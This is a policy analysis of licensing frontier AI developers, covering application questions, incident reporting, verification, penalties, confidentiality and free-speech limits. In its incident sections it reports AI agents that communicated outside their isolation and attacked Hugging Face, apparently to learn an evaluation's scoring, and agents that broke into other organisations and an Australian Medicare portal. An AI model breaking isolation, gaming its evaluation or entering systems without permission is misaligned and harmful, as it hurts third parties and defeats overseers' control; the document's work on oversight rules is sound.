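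The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote a more detailed scheme in its *Model Legislation* (2024). The bill, called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, combined permits with hardware monitoring, liability rules and emergency powers. The blogger thezvi went through it clause by clause in *RTFB* the same year. The bill would require four permits for high-concern systems, covering hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment.

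Before training, an applicant would describe the model's maximum intended capabilities and explain why they were safe. It would also provide a theory predicting how those capabilities would develop, a plan for responding if they developed differently, and a budget and schedule for computing power. The response plan could include halting the run and telling the government. The applicant would also have to guard against the model escaping during training. For deployment, the applicant would show that the model was "robustly aligned", meaning it reliably behaved as intended, and that the developer could trace the model's use, monitor it and shut it down. Officials would also consider whether the model could improve AI systems or survive and copy itself without help.

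The separate permit for weights applies between training and deployment, a period that a two-stage scheme can leave uncovered. During that time, a developer may store a dangerous model for months or sell a copy. Under the 2024 bill, a permit to hold one set of weights would not cover another. A security section in the training application could address much of this danger if it still applied after the training run ended.

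Systems that used at least 10^24 operations in their final training run but raised less concern would need registration instead of a permit. Their developers would register the people responsible, the maximum computation, the purpose, the location and any cloud service. They would test the model monthly and stop if it scored 80% on any specified benchmark. They would also register the model's final benchmark scores, though thezvi points out that it is strange to require these before training has begun. The drafters may have wanted a forecast, which would be reasonable.

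The strongest objections in *RTFB* concern how officials would use the answers. Officials would score each application against broad criteria, including the applicant's reputation, and the bill set no fixed pass mark. A developer could spend heavily on a model with little idea whether it would be allowed to deploy it. thezvi also worries about favouritism. Agreeing on tests and pass marks at the first stage would reduce both problems, though the regulator would still need discretion when a model did something nobody had thought to test for.

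The bill included a fast-track form of under two pages for specialised systems such as weather forecasting and fraud detection. A similar form would help frontier developers that update their models often. But the bill also required a new training permit for added "features", and thezvi found it unclear what would count as a feature. According to a reading by Google's Gemini model that thezvi reports, a new button might count but an improvement in speed would not, although thezvi considers speed more relevant to safety. Basing the requirement on changes in capability, safeguards or access would avoid this problem.

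### What developers already file

The disclosures that New York and the FRONTIER Act require would supply much of the content for both the training and deployment licence applications. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the July print from the U.S. House of Representatives require safety documents separate from the ownership filings.

| Item in the application | New York | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 print | What a form would still need to ask |
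|---|---|---|---|
| Planned computation, site and supplier | Nothing | Nothing | All of it |
| Security of weights | Practices for unreleased weights, in the framework | The same | Details for this model and site |
| Stopping conditions | How the developer reviews risks before deployment or extensive internal use | How it decides on deployment and internal use | Conditions for stopping training |
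| Test results | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Each assessment and its results | Abandoned tests and tests outside the framework |
| Safeguards | How the developer applies them, in the framework | How third parties assess their effectiveness | Evidence for this model |
| Internal use | Summary of any risk assessment, every three months | The same | What staff and agents use the model for |
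| Intended uses | In the transparency report | In the transparency report | Expected users |
| Release of weights | No separate item | New report if release requires a risk assessment | Tests on modified versions |

For these items, the form could ask for a link to the document, its date and the page that contains the answer. The date matters because developers can rewrite their frameworks, and New York gives them 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it. A licence should therefore refer to the version that the regulator reviewed.

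The transparency reports would usually arrive too late for a licensing decision, because both laws allow a developer to publish the report at deployment. A licence applicant would have to submit the report weeks earlier, perhaps as a draft, and then confirm the final version.

New York requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a new model, but only developers above the revenue threshold must include their risk assessments. A heavily funded start-up with little revenue could therefore publish a report with no safety results. An application form would have to collect those results from the start-up, while a company above the threshold could refer to its published report.

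The July print would go further than New York by requiring an annual independent audit of whether a large developer had substantially followed its own framework, with an explanation of any material deviation. An applicant could attach the latest audit instead of describing its own compliance.

Documents that developers prepare under EU rules can supply technical facts such as training time, which Annex XI of the EU AI Act covers. A sample framework from METR (2025) combines the requirements of the EU's code of practice with those of California's SB 53, which suggests that one document can serve several regulators. But under the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, European regulators receive this information only on request, so an American regulator would need to get its copy from the applicant.

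### The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's breaches

Two cases from July 2026 show how much depends on the definition of an incident. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

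On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

A question about denials and revocations would not have covered either case when the companies disclosed it, because no authority had yet acted. New York's incident reporting requirement might not have covered them either, even if the law had been in force. The state counts loss of control of a model or theft of its weights as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Its clause on catastrophic harm requires either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

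The remaining clause, New York's, covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. The agents' message board might qualify, since the evaluation was meant to test cyber skills, not deception. OpenAI could reply that unauthorised communication is not always deceptive, or that the attack did not demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic's breaches fit the clause less well, because the known facts concern badly configured tests.

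The FRONTIER Act's July print would cover any "loss of control" of a frontier model, whether or not it hurt anyone. That would probably include agents that left their test environment and attacked another company. Anthropic might argue that its models had followed their instructions in an environment that staff had set up wrongly. The bill does not define "loss of control", so the regulator would have to decide whether the phrase covers a model that was following its instructions.

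An application form could avoid that argument by asking about events:

> In the past five years, has any model that you or a listed affiliate trained, tested or used entered a computer system without its owner's permission, or bypassed a limit on its access, communication or monitoring? Has anyone obtained your unreleased model weights without permission? Include events during training and testing, and events that harmed nobody or resulted from a mistake in setting up a test.

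| Question or reporting duty | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Question on prior adverse actions | No | No |
| New York incident report | Perhaps, as deception | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act incident report, July 2026 print | Probably | Perhaps |
| Incident-history question above | Yes | Yes |

Both developers would have to answer yes once they knew what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If OpenAI had applied on 17 July, it could have answered no in good faith. Anthropic could have done the same in June if it had not yet discovered its breaches. The applicant should therefore also report how it looks for incidents, which test logs its staff have reviewed and when they last did so.

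No other applicant could have supplied the full answer. A company like Tarn that used Opus 4.7 in its product could not have known about Anthropic's internal tests. Hugging Face could have reported the break-in, but at first could not have said who was responsible. If both victims and developers report breaches, the regulator can compare the dates and methods and may find a connection that neither company has noticed. If a contractor ran an evaluation, the form should name the contractor, since it may hold the only complete logs.

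The regulator should look at how long the developer took to discover each incident, which is more informative than the number of incidents. A developer that reviews every test log will find more incidents than one that reviews none, so a form that penalised each "yes" would discourage developers from looking. OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the attack to identify its agents' part in it, and did so only after the victim had gone public. That delay should raise doubts about OpenAI's monitoring at the time, whatever the regulator thinks of the model.

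Each incident should have its own row showing when it happened, when and how it was discovered, which systems it affected and what the developer changed afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported on 31 August that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A regulator would need the incident's date, not just the disclosure date, to tell whether it happened before or after Anthropic made its changes.

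## Checking, updating and penalising false answers

A well-drafted question achieves little if the regulator accepts the applicant's answer without checking it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has tested American controls on radioactive materials three times by posing as companies that wanted to buy them, and each time its investigators got further than the controls should have allowed.

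### Licences for companies that did not exist

The NRC licenses the radioactive materials that hospitals, factories and builders use, although most states have taken over this work within their borders. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, describe how GAO investigators incorporated two companies under false names and sent nearly identical applications to the NRC and to one of these states. One investigator posed as company president and another as radiation safety officer. The investigators claimed that the companies wanted to buy machines, common on building sites, that contain small amounts of radioactive material. They got everything they needed for the NRC application from the agency's website, except for a safety training course.

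An NRC examiner phoned nine days later to ask for corrections. One was a promise to return the machines to the company's office before moving them to a new building site. The company had no office or building sites, but the investigators faxed the promise anyway, and the licence arrived about four weeks after they applied. NRC guidance listed 12 checks, such as looking the company up online, but examiners could skip them if they saw no reason for suspicion.

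The investigators then altered the paper licence to remove its limit on quantity. Two suppliers agreed to sell them machines, and one offered a discount for buying more. The state's examiner, by contrast, said she would visit the premises before deciding, so the investigators withdrew that application.

The NRC suspended this kind of licensing while it decided what to change. In 2008 it dropped its "good faith presumption", under which staff assumed that applicants were honest, and told its own offices and the states to visit every applicant they did not know. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports a second test of these rules, with three new companies. This time the investigators rented premises but left them empty.

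Two regulators refused to grant a licence. Officials at one asked for a state business licence, which the company did not have, and could not confirm the work history that GAO had invented for its safety officer. The third regulator had the longest and most detailed application form. Its official accepted promises that the company would hire staff and build secure storage later, and gave the investigators the licence at the end of the visit. The state later concluded that the official had not followed all its procedures, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. The investigators used the real licence and an altered copy to get two suppliers to agree to sell to them. The combined quantity fell into a more dangerous class, for which applicants had to pass a security review.

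The NRC retrained its staff, and since 2019 its guidance has required in-person visits that include questions about security. But someone who forges a licence can avoid these checks. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes a third test, in which investigators used forged licences to buy radioactive material from two suppliers, then refused the shipments on delivery. A draft rule would have made suppliers check such licences with the regulator, but the commissioners split two to two on it in March 2024. GAO had seen no further action by March 2026.

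These tests involved only a handful of applications, so they cannot show how often real applicants lie. Nobody could pass off an invented frontier developer as real for long, because a company with 50,000 chips has suppliers, landlords and hundreds of staff. The third case in the 2016 report is the most relevant to AI, because a real developer could also describe security that it has not yet built. An official should treat such a description as a plan and make the licence take effect only after someone has inspected the finished security.

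Developers could also alter their licences. If cloud companies accepted a copy as proof, Halden AI could change the permitted computation on its copy from 2 × 10^26 operations to 2 × 10^27 before renting more machines. With so few licensees, an AI regulator could easily require cloud companies to confirm the current terms with it directly.

### What a false answer must get past

An oath attaches a person's name to the answers, and that person may ask colleagues harder questions before signing. It does not verify the answers, and only the fear of prosecution deters a liar from signing. New York's A3356 requires an oath, but § 1428 and the FRONTIER Act's disclosure statement do not. The form should also require signatories to state what they checked, since a chief executive could otherwise swear to a list of owners without having read it.

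Fingerprint checks catch applicants who give a false name or leave out an American arrest. The FBI compares the prints with its criminal records, so applicants cannot hide a record by changing their name or moving to another state. However, the records often lack the outcome of a case, and they would not show that someone had falsified test results unless the police had become involved. They also mostly leave out foreign convictions, so a clean result would be weak evidence about the earlier lives of the many AI researchers who grew up outside the United States.

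During a site visit, an applicant's premises and staff have to match what it wrote on the form. If Halden AI claims that only forty people can access its model weights, an inspector can ask to see the live access list and have an engineer who is not on it try to open the files. Much of the computing may be in rented data centres, so the inspector would need to visit those too or get records from their operators.

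Shared regulatory databases make it harder for applicants to conceal a bad record in another state. NMLS, the system for mortgage lenders and money transmitters, gives each company and individual a number that stays the same across states. If Ohio revokes a mortgage broker's licence and enters the decision in NMLS, Oregon can find it under that number and check the broker's application against it. The broker cannot edit this record. Federal law also bars the broker from getting a new licence unless Ohio formally vacates the revocation.

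The National Practitioner Data Bank serves a similar purpose for American doctors. Insurers report malpractice payments to it, licensing boards report penalties, and hospitals report when they restrict a doctor's right to practise there. Hospitals must search it before admitting a doctor to their staff and every two years afterwards. They must also report doctors who resign while under investigation, so that doctors cannot avoid having a revocation to disclose by leaving first.

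The data bank depends on the reports it receives. Hospitals do not have to report restrictions of 30 days or less, which gives them a reason to choose a short one. In 2009 the advocacy group Public Citizen found that almost half of American hospitals had never reported a restriction. Whoever runs an AI database should likewise expect some authorities not to report, particularly if they have promised confidentiality in a settlement. The database could start as a simple list that DIGIT, the Commerce Department and the European Commission update, without the years of work that went into the mining industry's database.

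To check a foreign record, the regulator should ask the foreign authority directly. Medical regulators often want a doctor's certificate of good standing to come straight from the authority that issued it, so that the doctor cannot alter it. Securities regulators in more than a hundred countries have signed an agreement to help one another with enforcement inquiries. Halden AI's withdrawn application in a second country would probably appear only in that country's files. Officials there might need the company's consent to release them, so the form should include a signed consent.

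An applicant should also list every country where it has sought permission to train or deploy a model, so that the regulator knows which governments to ask. An applicant that could leave countries out could hide a refusal. If a foreign government does not reply, the regulator should record the question as unanswered and not assume that the applicant has a clean record there.

### The duty to keep answers true

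These checks happen only once, and the answers may be out of date a month later. Renewal is the simplest remedy, but a false answer could stay on file for two years in New York, or one year under the FRONTIER Act, before the developer had to renew. Neither law defines the "material" change that would require an earlier update.

The FCC's rule 1.65, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Substantial and significant changes in information furnished by applicants to the Commission*, is more precise. Applicants must correct a pending application as promptly as possible, and within 30 days unless they have good cause for delay. An application counts as pending even after the commission grants it, until the time for appeals runs out. Broadcasters must also report each year any adverse finding that bears on their character, even one they are appealing. They must make "diligent, good faith efforts" to learn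 of such findings, so a parent company cannot avoid the duty by not asking its stations.

NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), the text of 10 CFR 50.9, requires everything nuclear licensees give the commission to be complete and accurate in all material respects. If licensees identify information with significant implications for public safety or security, they must also report it within two working days of identifying it. The duty of accuracy also applies to the kind of licence that GAO's investigators obtained, according to eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information*, but it did not stop them from getting one for a company they had made up.

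The word "identified" in the nuclear rule protects a licensee that honestly misses something, but it could also reward one that avoids looking. Reactor operators have inspectors on site who would notice this, whereas a developer that never reviewed its test logs might never identify anything to report.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

A breach in Australia shows how much it matters when a reporting deadline starts. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government released in November. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

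OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 29 days later. It sent the email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff did not see it for almost 36 hours.

None of the licensing rules above applied to OpenAI in this case, and the company notified the agency it had breached rather than a licensing regulator. The table shows when each rule would have required a report if OpenAI had held or sought a licence under it. It uses 12 August as the date of discovery, although the company may have known earlier.

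| Rule | When the period starts | Last day to report | Was 10 September in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.9 | When the licensee identifies the information as significant for safety or security | 14 August | No, if OpenAI had judged the breach significant |
| FRONTIER Act incident report, July 2026 print | When the developer has a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 15 August | No, if the breach counts as a loss of control |
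| FCC rule 1.65 | When an answer on a pending application stops being accurate | 19 July, or 11 September if counted from discovery | Only if counted from discovery |
| New York § 1428 | When reported information changes materially | None | Nothing to update |

A lawyer could argue that OpenAI was one day early under the FCC rule. But the rule also includes the phrase "as promptly as possible", and a company that already knew which portal its agent had entered could have sent a short warning the same week, which would have been useful because the portal stayed online until 15 September.

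A "no" to the incident-history question in July would have been false even if OpenAI did not yet know about the breach, so the application would have needed an update, unlike New York's statement.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

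Kwon's lesson suggests a two-step reporting duty, with a brief notice within two or three days of a reasonable suspicion and a full account some weeks later. Many companies delay because they want to be sure, and letting them correct the first notice without penalty removes that reason. Developers should also have to search their test logs regularly, much as the FCC makes broadcasters look for adverse findings.

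The Australian government was slow too. Its staff rated the breach as low-impact, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after OpenAI's email. A regulator that requires developers to name three contacts should also name one of its own, and should acknowledge each notice so that both sides know when it arrived.

### Honest mistakes, careless ones and lies

American regulators classify false answers in different ways. The FCC's *Truthful Statements* explains that since 2003 the agency has prohibited intentional falsehoods and written statements made "without a reasonable basis" for believing them. The second prohibition covers careless applicants who did not mean to deceive anyone. According to the rule's text on FindLaw, it also covers omissions that make the rest of a statement misleading.

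CommLawBlog's *From the FCC Police Blotter* (2012) describes a licensee that certified in August 2011 that it had corrected a violation. In October the FCC found the violation again. It proposed a $25,000 fine because the licensee had failed to exercise "even minimal diligence" before certifying, though it did not accuse the licensee of lying.

The two AI disclosure laws are stricter in that neither requires proof that the developer was careless or knew the answer was false. New York's § 1428 penalises anyone who "submits false information", and the FRONTIER Act's section 4(k) uses almost the same words. The error need not be material either, so in theory a wrong office number could lead to a fine.

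Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer breaks the law on transparency reports only if it "knowingly" makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression, and it has a defence if it acted reasonably and in good faith. The Act gives no similar protection to a developer that misstates its ownership, and this difference is probably deliberate.

Halden AI could easily make such a mistake by listing Fund A at 12% but leaving out the funds' manager, because it does not know the same firm also manages Fund C. If the regulator counts the two stakes together, the list is false. A small fine without proof of fault would encourage the company to ask its shareholders more questions, but it would be unfair if Halden AI had asked and the manager had lied. The FCC's reasonable-basis test would handle both situations better.

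### How much a false answer costs

New York's fine is $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or to correct false information. DIGIT can impose it only after notice and a hearing. Fines for a full year would total $365,000, or 0.073% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The U.S. House of Representatives print sets the federal fine at $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

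The federal bill also has a general penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking any part of section 4, which includes the disclosure statement. The government might use this penalty against a developer that filed a false statement. The developer would reply that Congress had set a specific penalty for that offence, and courts often prefer a specific provision to a general one.

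| Penalty for one year | Amount | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York § 1428 | $365,000 | 0.073% | 0.0018% |
| FRONTIER Act, disclosure penalty | $3.65 million | 0.73% | 0.018% |
| FRONTIER Act, general penalty, if it applies | Up to $365 million | Up to 73% | Up to 1.8% |

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $365,000 about every ten minutes. The federal disclosure penalty would hurt a start-up much more. A developer just above the bill's revenue threshold would average about $17 million a year in revenue, and the fine would equal more than a fifth of that, though only about 1% of its annual spending on AI.

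New York's small fine may be enough for now, since DIGIT must list a developer whatever its answers are, and lying on the statement therefore gains it little. A licence would give developers more reason to lie, because a false answer could decide whether they may operate at all. Even a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns about $1.4 million a day, so if a lie brought a launch forward by one day, the company could pay New York's fine for a year and still profit.

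The New York State Senate text also leaves unclear when the daily fine for false information starts, because it counts each day that a developer "fails to correct" the information. If the count begins only when DIGIT points out the error, a developer could hide an owner for two years and pay nothing by correcting the list promptly once caught. If it begins on the filing date, an honest developer that discovers an old mistake has a reason to stay silent. A better rule would count from the filing date but waive the fine for honest mistakes that the developer reports itself.

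Revocation is a much stronger deterrent. The Atomic Energy Act allows the NRC to revoke a licence for any material false statement in the application, and in 1978 a federal appeals court agreed that a statement can qualify even if the utility did not know it was false. In 1980 the FCC refused to renew RKO General's licence for a Boston television station, partly because of misconduct by its parent company. A court upheld the refusal in 1981 solely because RKO had not been candid with the commission, including about a securities investigation into the parent. RKO might have kept the station if it had disclosed the investigation.

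New York has no licence to revoke, but under the FRONTIER Act the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction to ensure compliance with section 4. A judge might order a developer to correct its statement, or perhaps to stop operating frontier models until it did. The threat of such an order would matter far more to a large developer than a penalty of $10,000 a day.

Criminal law covers deliberate lies even where the AI laws do not mention them. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency, whether or not under oath, can go to prison for up to five years. New York makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains a false statement, and a felony if the filer intends to defraud the state. But prosecutors have to prove what a particular person knew, which is difficult when one employee drafts an answer, lawyers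 edit it and an executive signs it.

A licensing law needs a penalty for serious carelessness, heavier than a small fine but lighter than prosecution. It could be a percentage of group revenue, so that the largest developers would notice it. The law should reserve revoking a licence for deliberate deception, or for repeated carelessness about something that could have changed the regulator's decision.

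### Which AI answers outsiders can check

Penalties deter false answers only if someone can discover them. Some evidence of ownership is available outside the company. American mutual funds publish their holdings, including stakes in private companies, and listed investors often describe large stakes in their accounts. If Halden AI had a British subsidiary, that subsidiary would have to trace its chain of majority control and name whoever was at the top, which should reveal the state behind Halden Holdings. Britain began requiring the people named in these filings to verify their identities only in November 2025, so older entries may be less reliable.

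A regulator can also check applicants' answers about lawsuits. Federal court records are searchable by name nationwide, but many state courts keep separate systems. Disputes that end in private arbitration, or in a settlement before anyone sues, leave no public record.

A developer's computing is harder to conceal than most executives' backgrounds. Halden AI said it would train on 50,000 chips. If each chip, with its share of networking and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs 50,000 × 1.4 kW = 70 megawatts. A developer that declared only 20,000 chips would have trouble explaining that much electricity use, and the chipmaker's invoices would show the larger number. But neither source shows whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. To find out, the regulator would need the cloud company's job records or the developer's own logs.

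Outsiders can rarely check which tests a developer abandoned, how many people copied its weights or whether its head of safety can really stop a training run. Medicare's systems did not detect the agent that broke into them, so even a victim may not be able to contradict a false answer about incidents. The regulator depends on auditors and people inside the company to check these answers.

The FRONTIER Act would give annual auditors access to all the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed. The developer would choose and pay the auditors but could not make payment depend on the result. It could also restrict note-taking and copying, which protects secrets but makes it harder for an auditor to prove a finding later. The auditors would not check the disclosure statement, so a licensing law should require them to check the answers in the application.

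An employee may know that an answer is false long before an auditor checks it. The federal bill would let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially, but the Under Secretary "may" review those reports, whereas reports from developers must be reviewed. The bill provides no similar channel for reporting a false disclosure statement.

Financial rewards could encourage insiders to report false answers. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects when the penalties in a case exceed $1 million. At $1,000 a day, the fine for a false statement in New York would take nearly three years to reach that threshold, and the reward would then start at about $100,000. Few senior researchers would risk their careers for that, so a regulator that relies on insiders would need either larger penalties or a reward that does not depend on the fine.

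## Confidentiality, public registers and limits on compelled disclosure

Former employees, rivals and journalists can expose a false answer only if they can read it. But a regulator that published Halden AI's whole application would also show thieves how the company protects its model weights. A legislature should decide separately for each item whether the answer goes to the regulator alone, to other regulators as well, or to the public.

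### BrokerCheck and the doctors' data bank

FINRA publishes brokers' records on BrokerCheck, a free website where anyone can look up a broker's past employers, regulatory penalties and many customer complaints. The National Practitioner Data Bank lets doctors see their own entries but withholds their names from the public, so a patient choosing a surgeon cannot search it.

A public record lets customers protect themselves when the regulator is slow. It also lets outsiders check how well the regulator and employers are doing. Egan and colleagues were able to measure repeat misconduct among financial advisers because FINRA publishes their records.

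Making a register public also gives people a reason to contest their entries. Brokers can ask arbitrators to erase a customer's complaint, and a customer who has already settled has little reason to oppose the request. FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023, but a public register may still be less complete than a closed one.

Many hospitals had never reported a restriction to the data bank even though patients could not see the reports, which casts doubt on the argument by defenders of the closed data bank that confidentiality makes hospitals report more candidly. A better argument for keeping it closed is that patients would read too much into a single malpractice payment. Similarly, few readers would know how to interpret a developer's withdrawn application or an open investigation, but a final revocation with published reasons is fairly easy to understand.

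Removing the names is an unsafe compromise because readers may still be able to identify who is involved. The data bank publishes an anonymous version of its records, and in 2011 a newspaper reporter combined it with court files to identify a doctor. The government took the file offline for about two months and restored it with new restrictions on its use. The FRONTIER Act print from the U.S. House of Representatives would have the Under Secretary report to Congress each year on critical safety incidents in "anonymized and aggregated" form. With perhaps a dozen developers, most readers could guess which developer's agents had attacked another company in July.

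### Would the public learn who owns a developer?

The lists of filers that would be published in New York and under the FRONTIER Act leave out contact details, but neither text expressly addresses the owners' names. The New York State Senate version of § 1428 refers to a list of "developers who have filed disclosure statements", which suggests only company names. But a list of company names would have no contact details to exclude, so the exclusion could mean that the drafters expected DIGIT to publish other parts of the statement. On that reading, DIGIT may publish the owners' names but does not have to.

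Someone could also request the statement itself under New York's Freedom of Information Law, which presumes that agency records are open unless an exemption applies. § 1428 contains no exemption for the disclosure statement. DIGIT could withhold an individual's name if releasing it would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy, or a company's information if release would cause "substantial injury" to the company's competitive position. Halden AI might find that injury hard to show, since a list of shareholders reveals much less than Halden's contracts with them.

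The federal bill exempts only the reports and supporting documents submitted under section 5, which covers independent verification, from records requests. The disclosure statement falls under section 4, so officials would have to rely on the ordinary exemptions to withhold it.

Britain and the EU treat public ownership registers differently. Britain publishes the names of most companies' controllers but not their home addresses. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule giving the public access to beneficial owners' details, because it interfered too seriously with owners' privacy. That concern is reasonable for the owner of a family bakery but much weaker for a person or government that controls a frontier developer, because the developer's decisions could affect people who never bought anything from it. An AI law could therefore make the names of controllers and large institutional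 holders public, while the regulator keeps the names of individuals with small stakes confidential.

### Trade secrets in government files

Exemption 4 of the federal Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, most courts treated information that a company had to submit as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm, or would make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

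The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much each shop in the country received in food-stamp payments. The court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. It did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency that withholds information must also reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, which brings back part of the competitive-harm question.

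If the application form promises confidentiality, Halden AI can probably prevent its ownership chart from being released under a federal records request. If the form warns that the regulator will publish the chart, Halden AI has little basis for calling it confidential. New York still applies a test of competitive injury, so the state might have to release the same chart even if a federal agency could withhold it.

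The FRONTIER Act protects the confidentiality of incident reports less securely than its wording implies. Developers would submit the reports "confidentially", and only staff who needed to know the contents could see them. But a federal law passed since 2009 must cite the relevant paragraph of the Freedom of Information Act to make records secret, and the section on incident reports does not cite it. Officials might therefore have to justify withholding each report under Exemption 4 or another general exemption. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports, and a state's own records law might then apply to its copy. Congress could fix both problems by citing the paragraph and requiring each state to promise equal protection before it receives any reports.

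Companies can also claim secrecy too freely. An Oregon law requires drug makers to explain large price rises to the state, which publishes the reports but generally withholds trade secrets. According to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020. Their trade association put the total above 10,500 by December 2023. The state could publish a secret if the public interest required it, but had never done so. An AI regulator should make applicants justify each claim when they file, and should set an end date for it, because a training plan that is valuable to rivals now may be worth little to them in two years.

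A government that publishes a trade secret may have to pay the owner, because the Constitution forbids taking private property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide company could have a claim to compensation for data it had submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality, but not for data it submitted knowing that the government might disclose them. The drug makers' general challenge to Oregon's public-interest exception failed in 2025, partly because the state's trade-secret laws had long contained such an exception. Legislators should therefore decide what will become public before any developer applies.

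### The file as a target

A complete licence application would be useful to a thief because it would describe where the model weights are stored, who can read them and which security weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed. The results of dangerous-capability tests could show which model is worth stealing, and the test questions might help someone who wanted to build a weapon.

Hackers have stolen confidential information from government agencies before. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, including details of their finances and relatives. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and traded on company announcements before their release. An AI regulator would also hold personal and unpublished company information, and would have to protect it from AI agents like the one that broke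 into the Medicare portal as well as from human hackers.

The simplest way for the regulator to protect sensitive documents is not to keep copies. Inspectors could read the most sensitive pages at Halden AI's offices and record only their conclusions. The regulator could keep a cryptographic hash of the document to detect whether Halden AI later replaced an embarrassing page. Halden AI would still have to preserve the original, with a heavy penalty for losing it. Among the documents it does keep, the regulator could store security plans separately from ordinary forms, on machines without an internet connection.

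This would make it hard for specialists in another agency to examine the pages. It would also weaken public oversight, since outsiders couldn't tell whether the inspectors had understood what they read. These drawbacks seem acceptable for the layout of a secure data centre but not for a decision to license a model that failed a safety test.

### Can the government make a developer speak?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and companies can invoke it to challenge disclosure laws. Courts judge these laws by one of several standards. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and the government usually loses under it. Intermediate scrutiny, the usual standard for commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and a law that directly advances it. Some factual disclosures need only be reasonably related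 to a legitimate purpose.

That last standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require the missing information because it was factual and uncontroversial, and the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception.

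*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law that required licensed clinics opposed to abortion to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court found that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion was a controversial topic. The court also refused to give speech less protection merely because the speaker needed a professional licence, so an AI regulator could not avoid the First Amendment by making disclosure a licence condition.

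*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required social-media companies to report to the attorney general how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The attorney general would then publish the reports. The federal appeals court for the western states found that the law probably failed strict scrutiny because it made companies give opinions on contested political subjects. The court reached this conclusion even though the companies would report to an official rather than directly to the public.

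Requiring a company to file facts with a regulator is easier to defend than forcing it to publish them. In its 2025 decision on Oregon's drug-price law, the Ninth Circuit distinguished "government reporting requirements" from laws that make a company address the public directly. It cited an earlier ruling that a tax form on cash payments did not compel speech in the constitutional sense, because the taxpayer only gave the government information and did not have to spread a message. The court also cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that professional fundraisers tell donors how much money reached the charity, but said that the state could publish the fundraisers' financial filings itself.

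The court saw "several compelling reasons" not to presume strict scrutiny for every filing. It did not definitively adopt that approach because it held that Oregon's law regulated commercial speech and survived intermediate scrutiny. The drug makers' association PhRMA (2026) asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision.

A legislature that wants the public to see a developer's safety information could follow the fundraising example. New York requires developers to publish their frameworks and transparency reports themselves. If developers had to file these documents with DIGIT instead, and DIGIT published them, the public would get the same information and the requirement would carry somewhat less legal risk.

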